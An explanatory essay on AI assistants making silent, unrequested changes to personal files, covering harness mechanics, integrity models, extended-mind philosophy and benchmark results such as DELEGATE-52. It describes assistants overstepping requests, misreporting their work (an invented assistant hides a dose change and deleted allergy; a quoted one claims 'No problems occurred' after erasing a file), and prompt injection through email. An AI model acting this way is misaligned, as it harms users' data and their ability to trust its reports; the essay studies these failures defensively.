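# Silent changes to personal information by AI assistants: data integrity, trust and verification

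## What an assistant can change, and what its user sees

An AI assistant is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change a person's stored information. The model itself only produces text, which the tools act on to open folders on a laptop, send and delete mail, move calendar entries, and save notes about the user that the assistant reads again in later conversations. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant released in November 2025, manages inboxes and calendars and runs programs on its owner's computer. Krebs on Security (2026) noted that it is most useful with complete access to a person's digital life. The large companies' products do much the same within limits the user sets. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page says the assistant can read, edit and create files in folders the user chooses, and can work on a schedule with nobody watching. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*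 lists creating and updating information in outside services among the available actions.

Data integrity means that stored information is complete and has changed only in ways its owner authorised. A silent edit, which is a change the user neither asked for nor saw, violates data integrity.

In an invented example, a woman keeps a 40-line plain text file about her health, with one line for each diagnosis, vaccination, prescription and drug reaction. She added the lines as she remembered them, so she asks her assistant to put them in date order. The assistant does so, but it also changes the recorded dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, from 500 mg to 850 mg and deletes the line "penicillin: rash, 2011". Metformin tablets come in both strengths, so the new figure does not look like a typing error. The assistant correctly tells her that the file is now in date order, but does not mention the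 other two changes.

### One request, step by step

Between the model and the file stands the harness, an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests and can restrict or record them. Each request is a tool call: a structured message that names a tool and fills in its details, such as which file to open. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "the model never runs anything on its own." The health file would go through roughly these steps:

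1. The user types her request. The harness passes it to the model, along with a list of the tools available.
2. The model emits a tool call to view the file. The harness reads the file and sends the contents back to the model as text. The user may see a line telling her that the assistant opened the file.
3. The model emits another tool call, this time to change the file. Depending on the settings, the harness either goes ahead or asks the user first. If it asks, she sees a *request*.
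4. The harness changes the file. This is the *effect*, and she sees it only if she opens the file and looks, or if the interface displays the changed lines.
5. The harness reports back to the model. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the whole report is "Successfully replaced text at exactly one location." The model does not see the new state of the file unless it asks to view it again.
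6. When the model has no more tool calls to make, it writes a closing message. The user sees a *description*.

A long task can repeat the middle steps hundreds of times. The model writes its final description from the conversation so far, meaning its own requests and the harness's short replies. No step in the basic cycle compares that description with what is on the disk. For financial transactions, OpenAI similarly warns that an approval or a ChatGPT message alone does not establish that a trade went through. It advises users to check the provider's receipt, but a text file on a laptop comes with no such receipt.

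The user mostly decides how often the harness requests approval at step 3. The settings in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and the approval card describes the app and the proposed action. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* describes a similar range, except that the assistant always requests approval before permanently deleting a file. That rule would not have helped with the penicillin line, because dropping a line from a file is an edit, not a deletion of the file.

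On its product page, Anthropic also promises that users can follow each step, including the files the assistant opens and the tools it uses. But on its safety page, it tells users not to expect to validate every command and to watch instead for unexpected patterns, such as access to files they never mentioned. The health example has no such pattern, because the assistant opened only the file it needed and wrote to that same file.

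### Rewriting the whole text or replacing a part

A model can edit a file by regenerating it, which means writing out the entire text, including the lines that should stay the same. Because the model generates those lines again piece by piece instead of copying them mechanically, any of them can come out different. For example, changing one word in a 40-line file this way could introduce unintended changes in any of the 40 lines.

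In a targeted replacement, the model's tool call contains the old text and the new text. The harness finds the old text in the file and swaps in the new, so the model doesn't output the rest of the file. Anthropic's version requires an exact match, including spaces and indentation. If the harness finds no match, or more than one, it should return an error and leave the file unchanged.

Because the match must be exact, a single mismatched space makes such an edit fail, as Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Edit*, a study of coding assistants. In their baseline tests, 93.4% of GPT-5's edits were free of formatting errors, compared with 75.6% to 82% for three other models. Edits can also fail because the searched text occurs in several places. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), 11 of 97 known-correct code edits failed in a search-and-replace format, all for this reason. "500 mg" could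 easily occur on several lines of a health file. With both kinds of failure, the harness at least reports an error and leaves the text unchanged.

Some harnesses give up part of that safety for convenience. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine matching methods in turn, from exact to loose. One of the looser methods looks for a block with the right first and last lines. If several blocks qualify, it accepts one whose middle section scores as low as 0.3 for similarity. The harness may then replace a passage that only resembles the one the model quoted, such as the wrong prescription in a file full of near-identical prescription lines.

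Rewriting avoids the matching problem, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as costly and error-prone for long files. Models still do it often. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave four OpenAI models a basic harness with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT 5.4 relied on the file-writing tool for 49% of tasks and GPT 5.1 for 81%. The stronger models used code more often, so newer ones may rewrite less. The choice of tasks also favoured rewriting, because Laban and colleagues excluded any that a short program could do alone.

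Sorting entries by date is near that border. If every line began with a date in the same format, a sorting program could reorder the file and couldn't change a dose. If some lines begin "spring 2011" and others "04/03/19", somebody has to interpret the dates, and a model that has just interpreted 40 lines is likely to write them all out again. Targeted replacement works poorly here because nearly every line has to move.

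An assistant can also delete part of a long file without having seen it. Anthropic's editing tool has an optional limit on how many characters of a file the harness shows the model. If the model sees only the first part and then replaces the whole file with an edited version of that part, it will delete the rest.

### Why a command's wording does not reveal its effect

Many assistants can also use the shell, the part of an operating system that runs typed commands. Shell commands can do almost anything the user can do, but their approval prompts are the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 290 public reports of assistants mishandling files, reproduces a typical case. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt displayed a dense one-line script built around `sed -i`, a command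 that edits files in place. The user chose the option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which allowed Codex to make other edits with that command, including to other files, without approval.

Short commands can be just as opaque. Approving `python3 setup.py` means approving whatever `setup.py` contains, and the prompt does not show the contents. A command's effect can also depend on circumstances that the command doesn't show. A script in the Linux version of the games platform Steam contained the line `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which normally deletes everything in Steam's own folder. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explains that when that folder was missing, `$STEAMROOT` was empty, so the same line became an instruction to delete everything on the system, and users lost every file they owned on any connected drive.

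Harnesses use lists of patterns to try to catch dangerous commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, ships with about 150 such rules and Codex with 120. Zhong and colleagues observe that a rule against `rm` doesn't catch `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python that removes the same file.

### Kinds of unwanted change, and their causes

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of assistants that go wrong on harmless requests, separates the deletion of data from unauthorised modification of a file or record. For personal records it helps to divide things a little more finely:

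- **Deletion** removes something by an explicit act, such as a command to erase a file or a message.
- **Alteration** leaves an item in place with different content. The metformin dose is an alteration.
- **Omission** happens when the assistant writes a new version and fails to carry something over. The penicillin line is an omission. No command to delete it ever existed, so no rule about deletion could have caught it.
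- **Insertion** adds something the user never wrote, such as a diagnosis.

Laban and colleagues estimated how much damage came from loss and how much from alteration by counting the elements of a document, such as the ingredients in a recipe, before and after editing. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion (mostly omission, in the terms above) and the remaining damage to corruption. Weaker models mainly lost content, while the strongest mainly altered it. Alterations are hard to catch by eye or by counting lines. A user who counted 39 entries could detect the missing allergy but not a changed dose.

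The same damage can come from any of several causes. One is plain *error*, such as a slip in copying or misuse of a tool. One assistant in Zhong and colleagues' survey tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, because "~" is the shell's shorthand for that folder. Error also includes forgetting instructions. When a conversation grows long, the harness may compress it, and a rule the user gave at the start can be lost.

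*Overreach* is doing more than the user asked. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) offers a usable test for it, with four conditions that must all hold: the user did not explicitly request the outcome, a careful assistant could have finished the task without it, it violates a normal expectation, and it came about through misreading, overgeneralising or making too much of delegated control. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave models a function with a one-line bug. In one harmless-looking case, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Asking models to keep as much of the original as possible cut the average excess change by about a third across all tasks. An assistant that dropped the penicillin line because a 2011 rash looked out of date would be overreaching in the same way.

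*An outsider's instruction* can reach the assistant through prompt injection, in which somebody hides a command in an email or web page and the model obeys it as if the user had given it. Anthropic says a successful attack requires that the assistant read content from outside the user's trusted sources and be able to take harmful actions. An assistant that looked up a missing date in the woman's email would meet both conditions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* lists this risk separately from data loss through the model's own errors when writing.

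A model's false account is *deliberate deception* only if the model had information showing that the account was false and gave it anyway. This is hard to establish from outside. Zhong and colleagues quote an assistant that reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, which they take as a sign that the assistant could not see what it had done.

### When nobody can check

The woman may be able to determine what happened to her file if she has an earlier copy, a record that the assistant could not have altered, or a clear memory of what the file contained. Without any of these, she cannot verify a change.

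Backups don't always preserve the user's original file. Anthropic removed the undo command from its editing tool in April 2025, and its documentation now advises developers to build backups into the harness. The documentation's sample code saves each backup next to the original, under the same name with ".backup" added, so each new backup overwrites the last. If the harness makes a backup before every edit, the second backup replaces the only copy of the file as the user left it. More careful designs keep a series of snapshots or hold changes until the user accepts them.

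A record is a reliable check on an assistant only if the assistant cannot change or delete it. Programmers often rely on Git, a tool that stores the history of a project, but Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps this history in an ordinary folder, which an assistant can delete or overwrite. A pharmacy's record of the metformin prescription meets this condition, as does a log on a server to which the assistant cannot write.

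Whether she remembers the original entry depends a great deal on the kind of change. She takes metformin every day, so she could notice that the 850 on the page is wrong. She last thought about the rash years ago, and the sorted file has no gap where the allergy was listed, so she would notice the deletion only if she remembered the allergy unprompted.

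## Theories of data integrity and of memory kept outside the head

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer security researchers worked out rules for which programs may change which records, and by what steps. In the 1990s, philosophers asked whether a written record could be part of the memory of the person who relies on it. The security research bears on whether the assistant should have been able to make those two changes to the health file, and the philosophy bears on what the changes did to the woman who trusts the file.

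### Biba's rules

Military computing already had secrecy rules for who could read data. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written by K. J. Biba at MITRE for the US Air Force, dealt with who could change it. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Logistics programs depend on the database in a national emergency, so very few people should be able to change it. A single secrecy level cannot express this restriction, because almost anyone may read the database.

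Biba therefore gave every program and every file a separate integrity level. A file's level reflects how much damage a bad change would do, and a program's level reflects how far its user is trustworthy. The strict version of the policy has three conditions:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as its own.
- A program may change a file only if the file's level is no higher than its own.
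- A program may call on another program only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

Information can therefore move only to the same level or a lower one. Suppose material passes from one file to another through a chain of programs. Each program is at or below the level of the file it reads, and each file it writes is at or below the level of the program. So the last file can't have a higher level than the first, however long the chain.

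If the woman's health file is at level 2 and mail from strangers is at level 1, an assistant at level 2 may edit the health file but may not open the mail. An assistant at level 1 may read both but may not change the health file.

A more flexible version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level as it reads:

new level = min(program's current level, level of the file it has just read)

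The assistant starts at level 2 and opens the health file, which leaves it at min(2, 2) = 2. One entry has no date, so the assistant looks for the appointment in her mail and drops to min(2, 1) = 1. The system then blocks it from saving the sorted list. An attacker's command hidden in that mail would fail for the same reason. It might well take control of the assistant, but by then the assistant could no longer change the health file.

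The low-water mark policy would block much of an assistant's useful work, which consists of moving information from mail into the user's own records. Putting a clinic appointment in the calendar, saving a plumber's new phone number and filing a receipt all mean writing to a trusted store after reading an untrusted source. MITRE concedes that the policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lock itself out of files it needs and can recover only by restarting. A restarted assistant could edit the health file again, but it would no longer have the date it had looked up.

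Biba also described a looser ring policy, which restricts what a program can write to but lets it read data at any integrity level. The program then has to judge whether the data it reads is reliable. Today's assistants are closest to this policy, because the user decides which folders they may change but leaves them to judge whether a stranger's email is reliable.

Another variant blocks nothing and records a "corruption level" for each file, which is the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into it. The health file's mark would show that material from outside mail might have reached it. That could help someone decide whether to check the file, but after a few months of ordinary use nearly every file would have the same mark.

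None of these versions would have prevented the metformin error, because the assistant needed no outside information to change 500 mg to 850 mg. Purdue University's *Access Control* lecture notes point out that a program must read a secret before it can leak it, but can introduce bad data without reading any. Integrity therefore always requires some trust in the program. Biba excluded a program's own faults from the policy and left them to program verification, which means proving in advance that the code behaves correctly.

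MITRE notes that a mechanism controlling access to whole files can't enforce a policy about parts of a file. The woman's request implied such a policy, because she wanted the lines moved without any change to their contents. Permission to edit the file allows an assistant to change the contents as well as move the lines.

### Clark and Wilson's model

When a company accepts an invoice from outside, a clerk enters it by a set procedure, someone else approves the payment, and an auditor later compares the books with the bank statement. In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned such practices into a model for computer systems. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the workshop met that October in response to the paper.

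In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change protected data only by running approved procedures. Each procedure must be a *well-formed transaction*, meaning that it leaves valid data valid. In double-entry bookkeeping, for instance, every change to one account comes with a matching change to another, so the books still balance. *Separation of duties* divides an operation among several people, so that no single person can order goods, confirm their arrival and pay for them. The person who certifies a procedure as sound may not run it.

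*Verification procedures* test whether the data are valid at a given moment, as an audit does. Each transaction must also write to an *append-only log*, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened. Clark and Wilson recalled that bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct mistakes with new entries instead of erasing them, so any erasure was a sign of fraud.

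Unlike Biba's strict policy, the model also allows untrusted data from outside to enter protected records, but only through an approved procedure that either converts them into valid data or rejects them.

| Element | What it would mean for the health file | A typical assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed transaction | A "reorder" procedure that can move lines but not change them | Lacks it. The file-writing tool accepts any text |
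| Separation of duties | Whoever edits the file does not also approve the edit or report on it | Has part of it. The user may approve the request, but the assistant both edits and reports |
| Verification procedure | A comparison of the lines before and after, and of the doses with the pharmacy's record | Lacks it. The harness confirms only that the edit went through |
| Append-only log | The old and new text of every edit, stored out of the assistant's reach | Varies. The harness handles every tool call, but may not keep a protected record |
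| Checked entry of outside data | A procedure that accepts a date from an email and nothing else | Lacks it. The whole email enters the conversation as text |

The reorder procedure would have prevented both errors. The model would read the 40 lines, work out when "spring 2011" falls, and return only a list of line numbers in their new order. An ordinary program would check that each number from 1 to 40 appeared exactly once and then move the lines. Because the model would never write out a line, it could not change a dose or drop the penicillin line, though it could still put an entry in the wrong place.

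A check for impossible values would accept the altered dose of 850 mg, and a consistency check would miss the deleted allergy because no rule requires a health file to contain one. To catch both changes, the verification procedure would need an earlier version of the file, or outside records that happen to include both the dose and the old rash.

Clark and Wilson's scheme also depends on people certifying procedures in advance. Nobody can certify a language model this way, because nobody can show that it will write valid text for every possible input. The obvious way to fit a model into the scheme is to treat its output as outside data, which an ordinary program must accept or reject. That works for reordering lines or adding a date, but it works badly when the woman asks for a clearer description of her symptoms, because no simple program can tell a faithful rewording from an unfaithful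 one. Schneier (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, calls integrity the part of data security that "we've never properly solved", and proposes storing personal data separately from the AI systems that use it.

### Otto's notebook

Biba, Clark and Wilson all treated a record as something to protect. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark (not the David Clark of the accounting model) and David Chalmers asked what a record is to the person who depends on it. They imagine two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too.

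Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. The belief was in her memory, ready for use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook. They hold that information counts as a belief because it guides what a person thinks and does, and Otto's entry guides him in the same way that Inga's memory guides her.

Clark and Chalmers then add Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but long ago wrote down 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. The two men differ only in what is written in their notebooks, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that the writing makes their beliefs differ.

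According to Clark's *Memento's Revenge*, the most common response to the Otto example is still that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and acquires a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He answers that nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory held the address and then consulted it. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so the extra step adds nothing to the explanation.

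Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person has ever written down. They list four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

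If an entry with these features is a belief, then anyone who edits the entry edits the belief, even while its owner is asleep. But the fourth feature matters greatly for silent edits. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes information that somebody has planted in his notebook, but they do not give a categorical answer. They call the fourth feature arguable, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs when someone tampers with their memory. In his later essay, Clark lists only the other three.

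Suppose the woman relies on her health file as Otto relies on his notebook. Without the fourth condition, the assistant has given her a new belief, that her dose is 850 mg. If the condition applies, the assistant has removed her old belief about the dose without replacing it, because she never accepted the new figure. With or without the condition, she has also lost her belief about the deleted allergy if she knew of it only through the file.

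In practice she probably relies on the file less than that. If a doctor asks about allergies and she answers "none" without looking, the file fails the first condition for that question. She also has her own memory of the metformin dose. Clark and Chalmers accept that there is no sharp line between such cases. Record and Miller report in *Taking iPhone Seriously* that both Clark and Chalmers count the iPhone as a case of the extended mind. Clark excludes mobile access to Google, because people don't automatically accept what they find there.

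### Objections from Adams and Aizawa

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies that people can think by picturing the overlapping circles of a Venn diagram, and the overlap also has its meaning by convention. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them later, which he thinks anybody would call memory. He quotes Adams and Aizawa conceding that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must involve non-conventional meaning, and considers the point closed.

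Their other objection has more force here. Human memory shows regular patterns, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Adams and Aizawa doubt that similar patterns govern people's use of notebooks, photo albums and handheld organisers, so they see no way for one science to study all of these as memory. Clark answers that processes inside the head may be just as varied, and that what matters is how the retrieved information guides a person. He grants that notebook entries don't change while stored, whereas biological memories undergo "underground reorganizations, interpolations, and creative mergers".

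An assistant with permission to tidy files overnight can reorganise entries, fill gaps and merge duplicates. This makes the file somewhat more like biological memory, which helps Clark's side of the argument, but it also takes away the stability that made writing things down worthwhile.

### Sterelny on deceivers, and Clark's reply

In *Externalism, epistemic artefacts and the extended mind*, Sterelny (2004) raises the objection that bears most directly on silent edits. As Clark presents the argument, the parts of an organism cooperate, and evolution favours reliable signals between them, whereas diaries and compasses are in a shared space where other agents may gain by deceiving their users. People therefore have to inspect what they take from that space in a way that they don't inspect their own memories. On this view, a store that needs such guarding is a tool and not part of the mind.

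Clark accepts that the danger is real but denies that people guard against it all the time. In studies of change blindness, viewers often fail to notice when large parts of a scene change during a short film. Clark thinks this happens because the brain treats the visible scene as a stable store and so doesn't keep its own copy. In his view, whether a source counts as part of someone's mind depends on how that person actually treats it. If Otto found that somebody was altering his notebook and grew cautious, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind. Clark suggests that if Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, the notebook may be as secure as it needs to be.

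This reply has the odd consequence that an altered notebook remains part of its owner's mind until the owner notices the change. So a woman who checks her health file against a backup every week has a weaker claim to it as part of her mind than one who never checks.

Otto's lack of worry is also weak evidence that his notebook is secure once an assistant can edit it. Habits of trust can match the real risks when those risks stay the same for years, as with a paper notebook that only its owner writes in. Giving an assistant permission to edit changes the risk quickly, and the owner's habits may take much longer to adjust.

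Parsell (2006) accepts that external sources need guarding but argues that this need not burden people, because they can hand the guarding over to their surroundings too. A program that highlighted every changed line in the health file would be such a guard, provided that the assistant couldn't switch it off.

### Whether tampering is an assault

Clark and Chalmers suggested near the end of their paper that interfering with someone's environment might sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with their person. Carter and Palermos developed this suggestion into an argument in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*. They argue that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault. If extended cognition is real, a device that is properly integrated with its user can be such a part, so intentionally compromising it would plausibly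 be personal assault as well as property damage.

The argument depends on what counts as "properly integrated", and Carter and Palermos set a stricter test than Clark and Chalmers. They require the person and the device to affect each other continuously. Phone numbers stored on a SIM card and a shopping list both fail this test, because their owner only stores the information and later reads it.

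Carter and Palermos illustrate the difference with a hacker who disables two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the owner of the other has spent two years adapting its folders, shortcuts and settings to the way he works. They count only him as the victim of an assault. They admit that he could restore most of this setup from a backup, and conclude that attacks on backups and online accounts are now the more serious worry.

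That test excludes a health file that its owner opens a few times a year, just as it excludes the shopping list. The definition of assault also requires intent, so a copying error doesn't qualify, however much the file matters to its owner. An outsider who planted a command to corrupt her notes could meet the intent requirement.

Carter and Palermos claim only that the idea deserves serious consideration. Chalmers goes further. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes him as writing that if the extended-mind hypothesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. In *Review of Cyborg Rights*, which discusses Palermos's later book on the subject, Capriati (2026) warns that rethinking personal integrity in this way could lump together things that should be kept separate. A wrong dose can injure the woman whether or not the file was ever part of her mind, so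 the case for protecting the file doesn't depend on settling this argument.

### The endorsement problem

Anyone who keeps information in a file has to decide whether to believe what is in it. *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) describes two decisions that the philosopher Santiago Arango-Muñoz distinguished in the use of outside aids. The selection problem is whether to rely on one's own memory or on the aid. The endorsement problem is whether to accept what the aid provides. For stored notes, endorsement means deciding whether the entry now on the page is the one its owner put there.

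Risko and colleagues give three reasons why people may be bad at this:

- People remember information less well when they expect to have a copy, so they have little to compare the copy with.
- They know this about themselves, so when an entry seems unfamiliar they have an innocent explanation ready: they must have forgotten it.
- They believe that computer files are reliable.

Together these make a false entry easy to accept. If the woman found an unfamiliar diagnosis in her file, she might reason that she keeps the file because she forgets such things. Clark and Chalmers require Otto to accept an entry automatically for it to count as a belief, which amounts to answering the endorsement question with "yes" every time. Rereading the file can't help her, because she would only find the same claim she is trying to check.

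A missing entry is worse, because the endorsement problem arises when a store contains information that a person can accept or reject, and deleting the penicillin line leaves no entry to judge.

### Predictions that experiments could test

The security models can be tested on assistants. Researchers could run the same tasks with and without a rule that blocks an assistant from writing to trusted files after it reads untrusted mail. If Biba's analysis holds, the block should stop changes that arrive through the mail but leave the rate of copying errors about the same. Researchers could also count the legitimate requests that the assistant can no longer complete under the rule.

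The relevant comparison under Clark and Wilson's model is between an assistant that may write any text and one that may only run narrow procedures, such as reordering lines. By design, the narrow assistant should not alter or drop any lines, so the open question is how many of people's requests such procedures could handle.

Experiments of this kind can test whether ordinary people treat their files as Otto treats his notebook. If they do, they should act on an altered entry about as readily and confidently as on a genuine one. Clark's account also implies that people who discover one alteration should become more cautious about all their files. These experiments can't settle whether Otto's belief is in his notebook, because Clark and his critics all expect Twin Otto to walk to 51st Street.

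If Sterelny is right, just telling people that somebody else can edit their notes should make them check more, before anything has gone wrong. If the warning made no difference, that would be evidence against his view that people are habitually on guard, but it would also make the danger he describes more serious. Carter and Palermos's conclusion is moral and legal, so surveys could measure whether people judge damage to a heavily personalised device to be closer to assault, but not whether they are right.

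The endorsement problem leads to the most specific predictions. People who expected to lose access to their notes should catch more changes than people who expected to keep them, because they will have remembered more. People should also catch more changes to facts they use daily than to facts they rarely think about, and more insertions than omissions, because an inserted line is visible and may look odd. Risko and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested insertions first, secretly adding a word to lists that people had typed themselves.

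## Tests of whether models leave the rest of a document alone

Testing whether an assistant did what its user asked is fairly easy, but testing whether it also changed something else is harder, because the tester has to know how the rest of the document should look afterwards. For the health file, the tester needs a correct version of all 40 lines and a rule for telling harmful differences from harmless ones, such as an extra space. Writing all of this by hand for hundreds of documents would be tedious.

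### Edits paired with their inverses

Laban and colleagues avoided this problem in DELEGATE-52, the benchmark used in their April 2026 paper, by including only edits that another edit can undo. The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, from Python programs and crystallography files to recipes, calendars and accounts. It has 310 *work environments*, about six for each kind. Each consists of a real document, five to ten editing tasks and a few distractors, which are related documents the model doesn't need. Most of the documents are between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. A token is the unit of text a model processes, and 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 English words.

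Each task has a forward instruction and an inverse instruction. The model turns the original document *s* into an edited version *t*. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it turns *t* back into a reconstruction *ŝ*. A perfect model would return the original, so nobody has to write a correct answer for *t*. The reconstruction score is

score = 100 × sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where sim runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a program written for that kind of document. The program compares contents, such as the ingredients in a recipe, and tolerates small differences in formatting. The next task starts from *ŝ*, including any damage, but the comparison is always with the original.

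Suppose the health file went through one round trip. The forward instruction is to split the file into four, one each for diagnoses, vaccinations, prescriptions and drug reactions, and to keep a note of the original order. The inverse is to merge the four files back in that order. The merged file has 39 lines because the penicillin line is missing, and the dose in the metformin line is now 850 mg. If each line counts equally, the score is 38/40, or 95%.

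In this example 39 of 40 lines are present, so by Laban and colleagues' count, 2.5 of the missing points would come from deletion and the other 2.5 from corruption. In their results, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by the weak models GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The method can't show which half of a round trip caused an error, and it can't cover edits with no inverse, such as making a paragraph clearer. A model that ignored both instructions would also get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps, and it rated the instruction as fully or partly carried out in 93.8% of them. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models did.

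### How the damage accumulated

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models over ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Three of the strongest scored as follows:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | After 20, if every round trip had cost the same share as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | about 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | about 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | about 56 |

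The last column is simple compounding. For Gemini, it is 0.968 to the tenth power, which gives a score of 72. The actual score was 80.9, so the damage slowed, on average, as the edits went on. But it continued in a longer run on fewer models, where GPT 5.4 was down to 58.7 after 100 interactions.

Repetition explains part of the slowdown. Each document has only five to ten tasks, so ten round trips often repeat some of them. When Laban and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 the same task ten times, its score fell to about 87, compared with about 67 when the tasks varied. They expect that ten different tasks per document would have caused more damage than they measured in their main experiment.

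Averaging may explain some of the rest. If half the documents lost nothing and the other half lost 6.4% in every round trip, the average after one round trip would be 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten it would be about 76, not 72, although no document's rate of loss had changed. So a flattening average doesn't show that the damage to any particular document tapers off.

The losses were very uneven. Laban and colleagues counted a *critical error* whenever a document lost at least 10 points in one round trip. These errors accounted for at least 80% of the total damage for every model. Only 38.1% of Gemini's runs had one by the end, compared with 49.7% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 55.2% for GPT 5.4. Critical errors lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all its runs, or roughly 50 points for each run that had one.

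The average loss of 19% is therefore a poor guide for the owner of one document. About six in ten of Gemini's runs had no large error in 20 interactions, while the others typically did serious damage, which an owner might well notice. However, "critical" refers only to the size of an error. The two mistakes in the health file would lower the score by only 5 points, too few to count as critical, but one of them could lead a doctor to prescribe penicillin to someone who reacts badly to it.

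### Which documents suffered most

Python programs were the main exception, losing under 1% on average over the 20 interactions, according to *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification that Microsoft published in May 2026. Laban and colleagues connect results like this with earlier findings that models do best where a program can check their answers, because developers can use those checks in training.

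Everyday documents, which include calendars, scored lowest. After one round trip, GPT 5.2 averaged 89.9 on them, compared with 97.3 on scientific and engineering documents. Scores tended to be higher for documents with a lot of repeated structure and lower for ordinary prose. Tasks that required splitting, merging or classifying material also tended to cause more damage than local changes to text. These correlations were weak and came from a single model. A person's notes would probably fall towards the worse end on most of these measures.

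The health file's short length, on the other hand, is an advantage. Laban and colleagues prepared versions of five documents, including a calendar and a set of accounts, at lengths from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on the shortest versions and 90.1 on the longest. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. A 40-line text file would probably be shorter than any of these versions, but a year of diary entries could easily exceed 10,000 tokens.

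Removing the distractors, which were irrelevant files, raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions (from 94.3 to 94.7) and by 6.3 points after 20 (from 71.5 to 77.8). An assistant with access to a whole documents folder can reach many more irrelevant files than the test supplied, although it may not open them.

### Why a basic set of tools did not help

In the main experiment, the models received the documents as text and wrote out new ones. When four OpenAI models used the basic harness for files and code, all four did worse by the end. GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 without tools and 68.3 with them, and GPT 4.1 scored 49.5 without tools and 40.4 with them.

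This result is limited evidence about commercial assistants because the harness had no tool for targeted replacement. A model that didn't write a program had to regenerate the whole file, just as it did without tools. Models might have done better with a replacement tool, at least on local edits, but Laban and colleagues didn't test one.

Plain copying seems to do much less harm than editing. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed a text along a chain, re-encoding it at each step with instructions to preserve its content. With a strong model, recall of the content, measured by questions about it, was still at least 0.973 after six steps. According to the paper, a collapse like the one in DELEGATE-52 requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. But this measure could miss an altered dose if no question covered it.

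In their clarification, the Microsoft researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test, not a measure of overall ability or user satisfaction. They add that the simplified harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but they give no figures for how much damage such systems prevent.

The models tested are also out of date, and no rerun of DELEGATE-52 on the models of late 2026 appears to have been published. Newer models would probably score higher, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Progress on unrequested changes has been less regular. In bug-fixing tests, Zhu and colleagues found that the newest models didn't consistently make smaller edits than the ones they replaced. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 made over four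 times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

### Office files with required and protected parts

An assistant can also change too little. If a doctor alters a dose, the new figure may need to appear in a prescription line, a weekly schedule and a letter to the pharmacy. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether models could carry a changed fact through scientific manuscripts, including passages that only implied it. The best system missed about 30% of the hard cases. An assistant could avoid every unrequested change by editing almost nothing, so a fair test has to check for missed changes as well as unrequested ones.

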